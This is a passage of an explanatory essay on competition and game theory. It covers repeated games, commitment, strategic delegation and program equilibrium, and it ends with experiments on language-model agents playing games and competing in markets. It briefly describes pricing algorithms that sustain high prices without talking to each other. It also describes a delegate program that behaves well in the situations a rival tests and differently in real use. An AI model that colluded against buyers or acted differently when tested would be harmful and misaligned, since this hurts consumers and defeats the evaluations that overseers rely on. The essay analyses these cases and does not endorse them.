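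An owner can also pursue other aims with the proceeds. In the three-firm market, an owner who wants to fund a hospital and an owner who wants a yacht both sell 30 units, and each has 100 left to spend. More generally, someone with good aims can copy whatever a ruthless competitor does to gain resources, and differ only in how they end up using them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after proofs about board games in which one player can do at least as well as the other by borrowing the other's strategy. Christiano was thinking of contests between humans and AI systems with different goals, but the same reasoning applies to other kinds of competition.

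In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI, distinguished two problems with competition. In the more familiar one, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be, as in an arms race, so all sides would welcome an agreement even if they can't reach one. Carlsmith was concerned with the other problem, in which some actors have aims that put them at a disadvantage. An agreement may then be impossible because the other side likes things as they are.

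His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants resources for a purpose must eventually stop growing and use them. The hospital's patron has this problem once survival depends on growth. If two funds earn 5% a year and one gives away a fifth of its income, the giving fund will be less than half the size of the other after a century. Blume and Easley's patient trader has the same advantage over one who spends. Nobody can bargain with locusts either, because the only thing they want to avoid is delay.

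Carlsmith lists other handicaps. A person who refuses to lie or steal can copy fewer strategies. The most effective method may cause the suffering that a good agent wants to prevent. People who care about frail human bodies have something to defend that their rivals don't, and people who stop to reflect may lose to people who don't. Some of these handicaps may turn out to be advantages, though. Traders who never cheat attract partners whom a known cheat can't, so refusing to steal might make up for the strategies it rules out. Carlsmith doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

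He concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least against locusts. This alarms him because whoever enforces the limits needs a great deal of power. How much power would be worth risking depends on how bad an unrestrained world would be, which he leaves open. Even locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with that sort of intelligence.

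Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about what competition produces. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed out that ocean plankton face competition about as fierce as any in nature, in water that is much the same everywhere, and that this has produced enormous variety rather than one dominant type. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common because others adapt to exploit it. The market described earlier, with two sizes of plant, has this property, so neither size drives out the other.

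Millidge argues that human values came from the same process. Groups that cooperated beat groups that didn't, so people evolved affection, which holds groups together, and anger at cheats, which protects them. He also argues that a population without pressure mostly drifts at random, towards things that nobody would recognise as good, and so disagrees with those who think values develop when there is slack.

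In his view, competition favours cooperative values when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and can remember and punish those who cheat. It also helps if they can't calculate everything, because they then rely on rules of thumb like "never steal" instead of working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. AI systems might fail to meet several of these conditions. One might become much stronger than the rest, or they might calculate well enough to do without rules of thumb.

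Millidge explains why competitors would be decent to anyone who can help or harm them, but says much less about why they would be decent to those who can do neither. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the hope that cooperation will preserve kindness. He fears losing concern for the weak, among other aims, and that concern probably depends more than the other values in dispute on someone having resources to spare.

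## When does strategic interaction widen the possibilities?

Unlike rivals who meet only once, rivals who meet every week can reward or punish each other, because each can base next week's choice on what the other did this week. Game theorists call this a repeated game, meaning the same game played many times by players who see and remember what happened. In the two-firm market, repetition can turn a single equilibrium into infinitely many. An actor can also do better by visibly giving up some of its options. Both facts count against the idea that rivalry only narrows what can happen, though it is less clear that either makes any individual freer.

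### Restraint between two firms

In the example market, two firms that sell 40 units each earn 1,600 a week. If each sold 30 instead, the price would rise to 60 and each would earn 1,800. Firms that meet only once can't count on each other to sell 30, because a firm whose rival sells 30 does best by selling 45, which earns it 2,025.

Suppose now that they meet every week, and each plans to sell 30 for as long as the other does, then switch to 40 forever if the other sells anything else. A firm that cheats gains 225 in the first week and loses 200 in every later week. Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the weight the firm gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. A firm might have a δ of 0.9 because it is impatient, or because there is a one-in-ten chance that the market will close before next week. The later losses are worth

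200 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 200δ/(1 − δ).

This is at least 225 when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, so above that level neither firm gains by cheating.

Most firms care about next week nearly as much as this week, so the threshold is easy to meet if rivals notice cheating quickly. If a firm could cheat for two weeks before its rival noticed, δ² would have to reach 9/17, so δ would have to reach 0.73. Restraint is also harder with more rivals. If eleven firms share the monopoly output of 60 equally, each needs a δ of about 0.77. The eleven firms in the previous section, which only just covered their fixed costs of 100, would each earn about 327 before fixed costs if they restrained output in this way.

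The firms can do this without talking to each other, which is one reason regulators worry about pricing algorithms that sustain high prices. Buyers are worse off, because they pay 60 a unit instead of 40.

### The folk theorem

In 1971 James Friedman proved a general version of this result in *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames*. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-off game by threatening to play that equilibrium forever once anyone deviates. In the market, this covers every division of profits that gives both firms more than 1,600.

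The folk theorem covers far more outcomes than Friedman's result. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Under the theorem, any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their floor can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. A firm's floor in the two-firm market is zero, because its rival can flood the market. The firms can therefore settle on any division of any total profit up to 3,600, as long as both get something. One firm might sell 55 units and earn 3,300 while the other sells 5 and earns 300. On a graph with one firm's profit on each axis, the outcomes covered by Friedman's result take up 1/81 of the area covered by the folk theorem.

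The firm earning 300 would gain from returning to the one-off equilibrium, where it would get 1,600, so its rival has to threaten something worse. Flooding the market would also hurt the rival, so the threat is credible only if the rival would still carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how to make such threats credible by also punishing anyone who fails to punish. With two players, any departure from the arrangement starts a fixed period in which each holds the other to its floor, after which both return to the arrangement. A player who departs during the punishment restarts it.

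A milder version of this works for two firms that sell 30 each. Suppose that after any cheating, each firm must sell 60 for one week, which brings the price to zero, and then go back to 30. Cheating gains a firm 225 but costs it 1,800 a week later, so a δ of 0.125 is enough to deter it. Getting the firms to go through with the price war requires a higher δ. A firm that sold 30 during that week would earn 900 instead of nothing, but would then face another week of price war instead of earning 1,800. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 0.5. The threat of a one-week price war can therefore sustain restraint at a slightly lower δ than the threat of competing forever.

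When there are more than two players, they may not all be able to punish one another at once. Fudenberg and Maskin then need an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward those who carried out a punishment.

Players may also be unable to see exactly what the others did. If demand varies and firms see only the market price, a low price could mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak. When both firms are meant to sell 30 units, an extra 5 lowers the price equally whichever firm sells them, so the price doesn't show whom to punish. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal of this kind. Its main condition is that the players have some combination of actions from which a departure by any one player can be statistically distinguished from a departure by any other.

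A known end date can eliminate restraint. If both firms know the market closes after week 100, neither has any reason to hold back in that week, and backward reasoning then rules out restraint in every earlier week. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game, a small chance that a player is irrational in the right way can restore nearly all the lost outcomes. Which outcome the players reach then depends on what kind of irrationality they suspect.

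### Cooperation in the laboratory

A theory that allows almost any outcome predicts very little, which is why Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called it "somewhat disappointing." Experiments can show which of the possible outcomes people reach.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player earned 25 points if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated, depending on the session. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After every round, a computer continued the game with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4, which serves as δ. Students changed partners after each game, and each played between 23 and 77 games.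 The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Chance of another round | 32 points for cooperating | 40 points | 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.8% | 18.7% | 39.0% |
| 3/4 | 25.6% | 61.1% | 85.1% |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every version except the one with a reward of 32 and a one-half chance of continuing. With that reward, the chance would have to be at least 0.72 for this to hold. Students learned to defect in that version, and first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% after more than a hundred rounds.

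But students often failed to cooperate even when they could have sustained it. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in 15 sessions. From the first game to the last, it fell in eight of these sessions and rose in seven. Students reached high cooperation in every session only in the most favourable version, which had a reward of 48 and a 3/4 chance of continuing.

One reason is that a player who cooperates first takes a risk. In the version with a reward of 40 and a one-half chance of another round, a student could cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good, or could defect throughout. Against a partner who follows the first plan, cooperating earns an average of 80 points over the whole game and defecting earns 75. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 37 and defecting earns 50. A student who cooperates therefore gains 5 points or loses 13 compared with defecting,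 and should cooperate only if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is at least 13/18, or 72%. In the most favourable version, a 16% chance is enough.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern in a larger dataset, pooled from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. But cooperation varied widely even when it could be an equilibrium. Two versions of the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, well above their equilibrium thresholds of 0.25 and 0.33. Yet 86% of players cooperated in the first version and only about a third in the second, where the loss from cooperating with a defector was about ten times larger. That loss doesn't affect the equilibrium threshold,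 which is calculated on the assumption that players already expect each other to cooperate.

The same risk affects the two firms. Suppose a firm thinks its rival may sell 40 every week, and must decide whether to do the same or try restraint. At a δ of 0.6, which is above the equilibrium threshold, restraint pays only if the firm sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will hold back too. At a δ of 0.9, a 6% chance is enough.

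Past experience also affects whether people cooperate. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. They also cooperated more after a long game than after a short one, although chance determined the length. Two groups with the same payoffs and equally sensible members might therefore develop quite different habits.

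The possibility of future interaction affects how much people cooperate. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a fixed length equal to the same average. These games had two players, two actions each and small stakes, however, and firms have more rivals to watch and more ways to cheat.

### Gaining by giving up options

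Commitment, like repetition, can make new outcomes possible. Suppose a firm in the one-off market can bind itself to sell 60 units before its rival chooses. The rival's best reply is to sell 30 units, so the price is 30. By giving up its freedom to choose any other output, the first firm raises its earnings from 1,600 to 1,800, while its rival earns 900.

The advantage depends on the first firm being unable to change its mind. Once the rival has settled on 30, the first firm would prefer to sell 45, which would earn 2,025. If the rival expected the first firm to cut back, it would have no reason to settle for 30.

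Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of this in bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) begins with a difficulty much like the one the folk theorem raises. If a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller would accept much less, both prefer any price in between to no sale. Each knows that the other would accept a worse price than the one he insists on if he had to, so reasoning alone can't settle the price.

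Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see this, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He called this kind of step a commitment, a visible and binding way of giving up some of one's own options.

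Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary politics and business. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that they can no longer accept a low offer. A government negotiates under a law that its legislature won't have time to change. A buyer can negotiate through an agent or a computer program with fixed instructions. People without such constraints may be at a disadvantage because they are free to give way.

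Commitments can fail, though. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. Both sides might also commit at once, each to a final offer that the other can't accept. If both firms bind themselves to 60 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether its rival has already committed, and expects to earn the usual 1,600 if neither does. Committing then raises its expected profit only if the chance that the rival has already committed is below 2/11, or about 18%.

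Which options a player gives up also matters. If a firm binds itself to the restrained output of 30, its rival will sell 45 and the firm will earn only 1,350. In matching pennies, a player who gives up tails lets the opponent know to expect heads.

Researchers can roughly estimate how often losing an option helps by generating small two-player games with random payoffs. They find all the Nash equilibria of each game and average each player's payoff across them, then delete one of the first player's actions and repeat the calculation. In one such simulation, the deletion usually helped the first player less than a third of the time and the second about half the time. The first player benefited most often when both players had many actions, such as six each.

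The two-plant market has three equilibria. In two of them, one firm builds a large plant and earns 2,400 while the other builds a small plant and earns 800. In the third, both firms choose by tossing a coin, and each earns 1,200 on average. A firm's average across the three equilibria is about 1,467. If it loses the option of a small plant, it earns 2,400 because its rival builds small, but if it loses the option of a large plant, it earns 800 because its rival builds large.

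These simulated figures depend on the size of the games and on treating all equilibria as equally likely, and real games don't have random payoffs. Still, losing even an arbitrary option is often an advantage, and the figures probably understate the value of commitment, since a person who commits can choose which option to lose.

Taking options away from a rival is therefore risky. If one firm persuaded the government to ban its rival from building small, it would give the rival the commitment it wanted. Pei (2016), in *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?*, gives an example in which a player who can remove only a limited number of an opponent's actions does best by removing none.

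### Who has the wider choice?

The folk theorem describes the outcomes a group can sustain, and it doesn't follow that any member of the group has more room to act. Even if a market has infinitely many equilibria, a firm is in one of them and can't gain by departing from it alone, so knowing that the others exist is of little use to it.

Members may have much less freedom to change their output. In the one-off equilibrium, a firm that sells 41 units instead of 40 loses 1. If the two firms instead sell 30 each, and would both switch to 40 forever after any cheating, a firm that sells 31 gains 29 this week but loses future profits worth 1,800 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. The firm has the same feasible options in both cases, but the threat that makes the better outcome possible also makes a small departure cost about 1,800 times as much.

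Restraint temporarily widens the range of outputs at which a firm can survive. With a rent of 1,600, a firm facing a rival that sells 40 units can stay open only by selling exactly 40. If the rival sells 30, the firm can cover this week's rent by selling anywhere from 25 to 65. But if it sells more than the arrangement allows and the rival responds by returning to 40, the firm must again sell exactly 40 to survive. The extra profit gives the owner more to spend, on a hospital for example, but doesn't give the firm much freedom over how much it sells.

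Expectations can limit people's choices just as much when nobody intends to punish anyone. In a market where everyone sells 40, an owner who cuts sales to 30 loses 100 a week until someone else does the same, even if the owner knows that a better equilibrium exists.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2009) extend their earlier result about small doubts to repeated games in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*. They show that almost every outcome the folk theorem allows is the only reasonable one under some slightly different set of beliefs, even if everyone knows how the payoffs add up over time and how patient the players are. Even when the folk theorem allows the group many outcomes, each player may therefore have only one defensible course, given their own beliefs.

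The objection is weaker when members can change the arrangement together. Two firms stuck at 40 could agree to try 30, and a group that finds its rules too harsh could adopt milder punishments. How much they can change depends on who can see what and who can penalise whom. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of cooperation among many people, stresses the same conditions.

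One person can also change what others expect, but this is easier in a small group. Students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment played in sessions of 12 to 20, and meeting one cooperative partner made them more likely to cooperate with the next. A few persistent cooperators might therefore lead the whole group to cooperate more, though they would give up some earnings themselves. A single seller among hundreds would lose money in a similar way and be much less likely to be noticed.

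## What changes when each side lets a program choose for it?

Owners often leave prices and output to a delegate, which is anyone or anything that chooses on an actor's behalf. A delegate might be a manager, a pricing program or an AI agent (a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal over several steps). Delegation adds an earlier stage to the game, in which the actors choose their delegates before the delegates play. Even if rivalry leaves the delegates almost nothing to decide, the actors may seem to keep their freedom, because they decide what the delegates are like. The value of that freedom depends largely on what each side can see of the other's delegate.

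### A manager who likes to sell

Suppose one owner in the two-firm market hires a manager and bases his pay on the firm's profit plus 30 for every unit sold. The manager will then sell more than a profit-maximiser would, whatever amount the other firm sells. If the other firm maximises profit and knows about the bonus, the first firm sells 60 units and the second sells 30. The first firm earns 1,800 instead of 1,600, the same as if it had committed itself to selling 60.

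The other owner can do the same. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) works out what happens when both owners choose pay schemes at once and the managers know each other's schemes. In the paper, owners can reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Production costs nothing in our example, so profit and revenue are equal, and we use a bonus per unit in place of the reward for revenue. An owner's best bonus is 30 minus a quarter of the rival's, so the two bonuses are best replies to each other only when both are 24. Each firm then sells 48 units at a price of 24 and earns 1,152. If one owner instead tells the manager to maximise profit while the rival keeps the bonus of 24, that owner earns 1,024 and the rival earns 1,792.

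So competition can fix the choice of delegate too, and in this market it does so faster than it fixed output. If bonuses can be anything from 0 to 60, one step of elimination leaves only those from 15 to 30, and a second leaves 22.5 to 26.25. Each step cuts the range to a quarter of its width, compared with half when owners chose output themselves. Firms also find it harder to survive. With a rent of 1,200, two firms whose owners choose output directly each have 400 left after paying it, but if both hire managers on these terms, each loses 48.

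Fershtman and Judd found that this result reverses when firms sell different products and compete on price. Each owner then wants a manager who is reluctant to sell, because a high price encourages the rival to charge more too, and both firms earn more than they would without delegates. The distortion in managers' incentives disappears as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason to create it.

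It also depends on which contracts owners can write. An owner could order the manager to sell 40, whatever happens. The rival can't influence such a manager, so its best reply is also 40, and both firms are back at 1,600. Fershtman and Judd doubt that owners would do this in practice, since they hire managers partly to respond to changes in demand and costs, which a fixed order would prevent.

### Instructions that respond to the rival

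An owner can also use a contract to set how the manager responds to the other firm. Suppose each owner pays the manager only for following this rule: sell 30 if the rival sells 30 or less, and otherwise sell 10 more than the rival. The managers choose at the same time, but each knows both contracts. They can both follow the rule only if each sells 30, so each firm earns 1,800.

Neither owner can gain by changing the instructions. If one owner tells its manager to sell 45, the other manager knows this and sells 55, so the price drops to 20 and the first owner's firm earns 900. That firm would earn less than 1,500 from any other output above 30, and less than 1,800 from any output below 30.

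*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that if the contracts are common knowledge, every outcome that can't be improved for one owner without hurting another can become the unique equilibrium of a suitable delegation game. *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* (Polo and Tedeschi) extends this to every outcome that leaves each owner with at least their floor. This resembles the folk theorem but doesn't require repetition, because the delegates carry out the threat in the same round.

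Polo and Tedeschi also explain why Fershtman and Judd found only one equilibrium. A bonus raises a manager's output by the same amount whatever the rival does. A contract that also depends on the rival's profit can change how strongly the manager reacts to the rival, which lets owners support almost any division of the market.

All of this requires each side to know the other's real instructions. If an owner can secretly tell the manager to sell 45, the rival's manager still expects 30 and sells 30, and the cheating firm earns 2,025. Both owners can foresee this, so each firm goes back to selling 40. Michael Katz proved in 1991 that with secret contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) recount in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*.

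A public contract that the owner can secretly rewrite is no better, since the rival's manager responds to the published version. Polo and Tedeschi find an exception when side payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. The original contract can then penalise any departure enough that the owner would lose by compensating the manager for it. Open renegotiation may even help. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that two firms that can revise their contracts before the final versions become common knowledge can reach any of a wide range of outcomes, including the one with the highest joint profit.

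Secret instructions can still matter if the rival sees that somebody has hired a delegate. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, a proposer makes an offer that a responder can accept or refuse. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer does the reverse, and refusal gives both nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts the low offer. But if the responder has paid for a delegate, the proposer may infer that the delegate will refuse low offers, since the responder would have no reason to pay for one who accepts them. A proposer who thinks refusal at least 80% likely does best to make a high offer. In another equilibrium, the proposer assumes that any delegate would accept a low offer, so the responder doesn't hire one. Koçkesen and Ok think this equilibrium is less plausible, though their argument assumes that nobody changes the contract once play has begun.

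### Programs that read each other

A player who delegates to a computer program can show the rival its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without programs, both defect. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

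*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in a 1984 paper by McAfee, written before the idea had its current name. The program also works in the market. Suppose both firms submit a program that sells 30 units if the other firm's program is identical and 40 if it is not. Each firm then earns 1,800, and a firm that switches to a different program while the other does not can earn at most 1,600.

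The programs cooperate only if they match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programmers who both want to cooperate but work separately would almost certainly fail. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely in practice.

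One fix is to have the program look for a proof of how the other program will behave, instead of comparing their code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász and colleagues, describes programs that can cooperate with differently written programs and never cooperate with one that defects. A later version, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Because a sound proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

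DupocBot also cooperates with its own copy, provided that the maximum proof length is large enough. This looks circular, because DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that it cooperates. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If this had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, which both copies find.

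Small differences in design can still matter a great deal. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot was defecting, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default, CupodBot cooperates by default, and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

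Another repair is to run the rival's program and copy what it does. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise doing what the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and each level above copies that choice, so both cooperate. A program that always defects against it gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 from cooperating. Against such a program, the owner of Oesterheld's program gets 0.9 on average, instead of the 1 from always defecting.

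Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulation takes the place of the previous round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note another advantage of programs of this type, that they respond identically to any two programs that behave the same way. Long searches and simulations take computing time, but *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a folk theorem even when players' payoffs are reduced according to the time their programs use.

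### When a rival sees only part of the program

Most real delegates are harder to inspect than this. A company may let a rival question its AI agent but keep the underlying model private. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the rival observes, the possible outcomes are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. This is close to Katz's result about secret contracts.

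Testing a rival's program works only if the program can't distinguish a test from actual use. A firm that knows which hundred situations its rival will test can submit a program that behaves well in those and differently in the market. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread.

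But transparency doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Duclaux and colleagues show that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium no matter how much access the programs have to each other. If two owners each submit a program that always defects, neither has a reason to change it, even with complete access to each other's code.

### Choosing AI agents, with and without a mediator

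The same game arises one level up when people choose AI agents. The position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each party chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The first number in each cell is the first party's payoff.

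| Second party's agent | First party: strong model | First party: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other side does, the first party does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. A party that wants the highest payoff therefore has no real choice of delegate. Both end up with 3.90, although both would get more if they used strong models without the tool (only slightly more for the first party).

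The tool mostly helps its user take a larger share. It adds 0.24 to what the parties have to divide but costs 0.91, and when the second party uses it, that party gains only 0.05 while the first loses 0.72. Madmon and Tennenholtz suppose that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, bans the tool. Both parties then choose cheap models, and their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party loses slightly, but the first gains more than enough to compensate it.

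A mediator can also leave every option open and change the payoffs. In another of their examples, two parties must choose a format for their agents' messages. The first prefers ordinary language and the second a structured format. They get 5 and 3 respectively if both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use the structured format, and −2 each if they fail to match. The mediator promises the first party an extra 6 if it uses ordinary language and the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first party's best choice whatever the second does, so the second party uses it too and the mediator never has to pay. For a fairer result, the mediator could toss a coin and recommend one format to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, and each would get 4 on average.

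These examples illustrate what a mediator could do, and their payoffs are assumed. The bargaining example is also sensitive to small changes in the numbers, since the second party would drop the tool voluntarily if it cost about 0.05 more. A real mediator would need to know the payoffs fairly well, have enough control over the platform to enforce its rules, and want the parties to do well. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans on useful tools can hold back innovation and that some markets may correct themselves without a mediator.

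AI agents might also help people reach agreements they couldn't reach on their own. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents will make it much easier to state preferences and enforce contracts. Some good methods for matching workers to jobs, for example, require each person to rank a huge number of options. Few people would do this by hand, but an agent might produce the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

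Another of their examples is a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will hurt her chances. If applicants and employers commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, asking no longer reveals anything about the applicant. She can then safely use an option she previously had only in principle.

Letting programs act for people can also make things worse. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when an agent can write a tailored application for almost nothing, each applicant has a reason to send more of them, and employers may receive too many to find the right person. An applicant who sends fewer barely reduces the total and may be overlooked.

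### Does choosing the delegate preserve the choice?

An owner who faces the copy-matching program has only one good delegate, an exact copy. Against DupocBot, the owner can use any program that DupocBot can prove will cooperate. The later repairs therefore give people more freedom in choosing a delegate, but so far this applies mainly to simple programs. It is much harder to prove how an agent built on a language model will act, so a rival would probably have to rely on tests.

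The owner's choice also means less if the agent doesn't do what the owner wants. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between people being unable to state their preferences fully and the agent misunderstanding what they did state. They expect fewer problems for someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, than for someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. An agent provided by a shopping platform may also steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues argue for these points but don't measure how often such failures occur. If a rival can inspect the agent and the owner can't replace it, a misunderstanding commits the owner as firmly as a correct instruction would.

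Competition may determine which delegate an owner appoints, even when the delegate is perfectly obedient, as it did with the sales bonus of 24. Owners with slack still have some choice. Refusing to pay the bonus costs an owner 128, which a firm with a rent of 800 can afford but a firm with a rent of 1,100 can't. When a delegate's instructions can respond to the rival's instructions, many more arrangements are possible. But an owner usually needs the other side's cooperation to move from one arrangement to another, and gives up any say once the delegates start to play.

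## How do AI agents behave when they compete?

How AI agents compete greatly affects what an owner gains or loses by appointing one. They calculate quickly and are trained on text that includes textbooks on competition, so one might expect them to play closer to equilibrium than people do. If they do, handing decisions to them would leave rivals with fewer sensible options than they have now.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. Agents easily find the equilibrium of a one-round game when their instructions mention only the current round, or when the opponent already plays it. Two agents that expect to meet again often settle on an outcome that is more profitable for both. None of the studies below had people play the same games, so comparisons with human players can only be indirect.

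### A proof that agents reach equilibrium

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) makes the most general case for convergence. "Zero-shot" here means without special training for the game.

The proof builds on a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If each player in a repeated game initially gives the other's true strategy some probability and updates by Bayes' rule, their forecasts become accurate, at least about the path that play actually takes. If each player also makes the best reply to those forecasts, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

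Language models don't fit the last step, because their answers are partly random and they don't reliably pick the option with the highest expected payoff. Kang assumes instead that an agent draws one guess about its rival's strategy, with a probability equal to its belief in that guess, and plays the best reply to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, acting on a single draw lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10% would draw two different ones 18% of the time, so it loses at most 0.18. At 99%, the limit is about 0.02. The randomness therefore matters very little once the agent has enough evidence to be nearly sure of its rival's strategy.

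The proof assumes that the agent's guesses include the rival's true strategy. This is a fairly demanding assumption when the rival is learning too, because its strategy then includes how it learns. The proof also does not cover games without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

The proof concerns equilibria of the repeated game, which matters more for how much choice remains. The folk theorem allows infinitely many such equilibria, and agents that fully satisfy Kang's theorem could still end up at almost any of them.

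Kang tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, by having two copies play each other in five games. The first three were a prisoner's dilemma, a game whose players want to match but prefer different options, and a contest between shops that can run promotions or start a price war. The other two paired a helper with someone who may work or shirk, and a buyer with a seller who may supply poor goods. Each test had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. Some agents just named a move, and some first predicted the rival's next move. Others picked the rival's likely strategy from a short list, and a planning procedure then simulated possible replies and chose the best.

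In rounds 190 to 200, all three kinds of agent matched an equilibrium every time in every game, except that agents that simply named a move never matched one in the buyer and seller game. The test was lenient because it accepted both the one-off equilibrium and a cooperative one, so half of all possible outcomes would have passed in four of the five games.

Kang then described a particular cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agents to expect their rival to follow it. Agents with the planning procedure kept to the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game when they knew the payoffs, and in 73% to 79% when they had to learn them from noisy results. Agents without the procedure never kept to that path in late rounds, even with known payoffs. They mostly played the equilibrium of the one-off game, despite being told that the rival would probably cooperate. They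 were more rigid than the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, most of whom cooperated when conditions favoured it, though the payoffs were different.

### Two agents in one market

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put language models in a market much like the example, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. The firms also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. The models saw past results but not the formulas behind them. They were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

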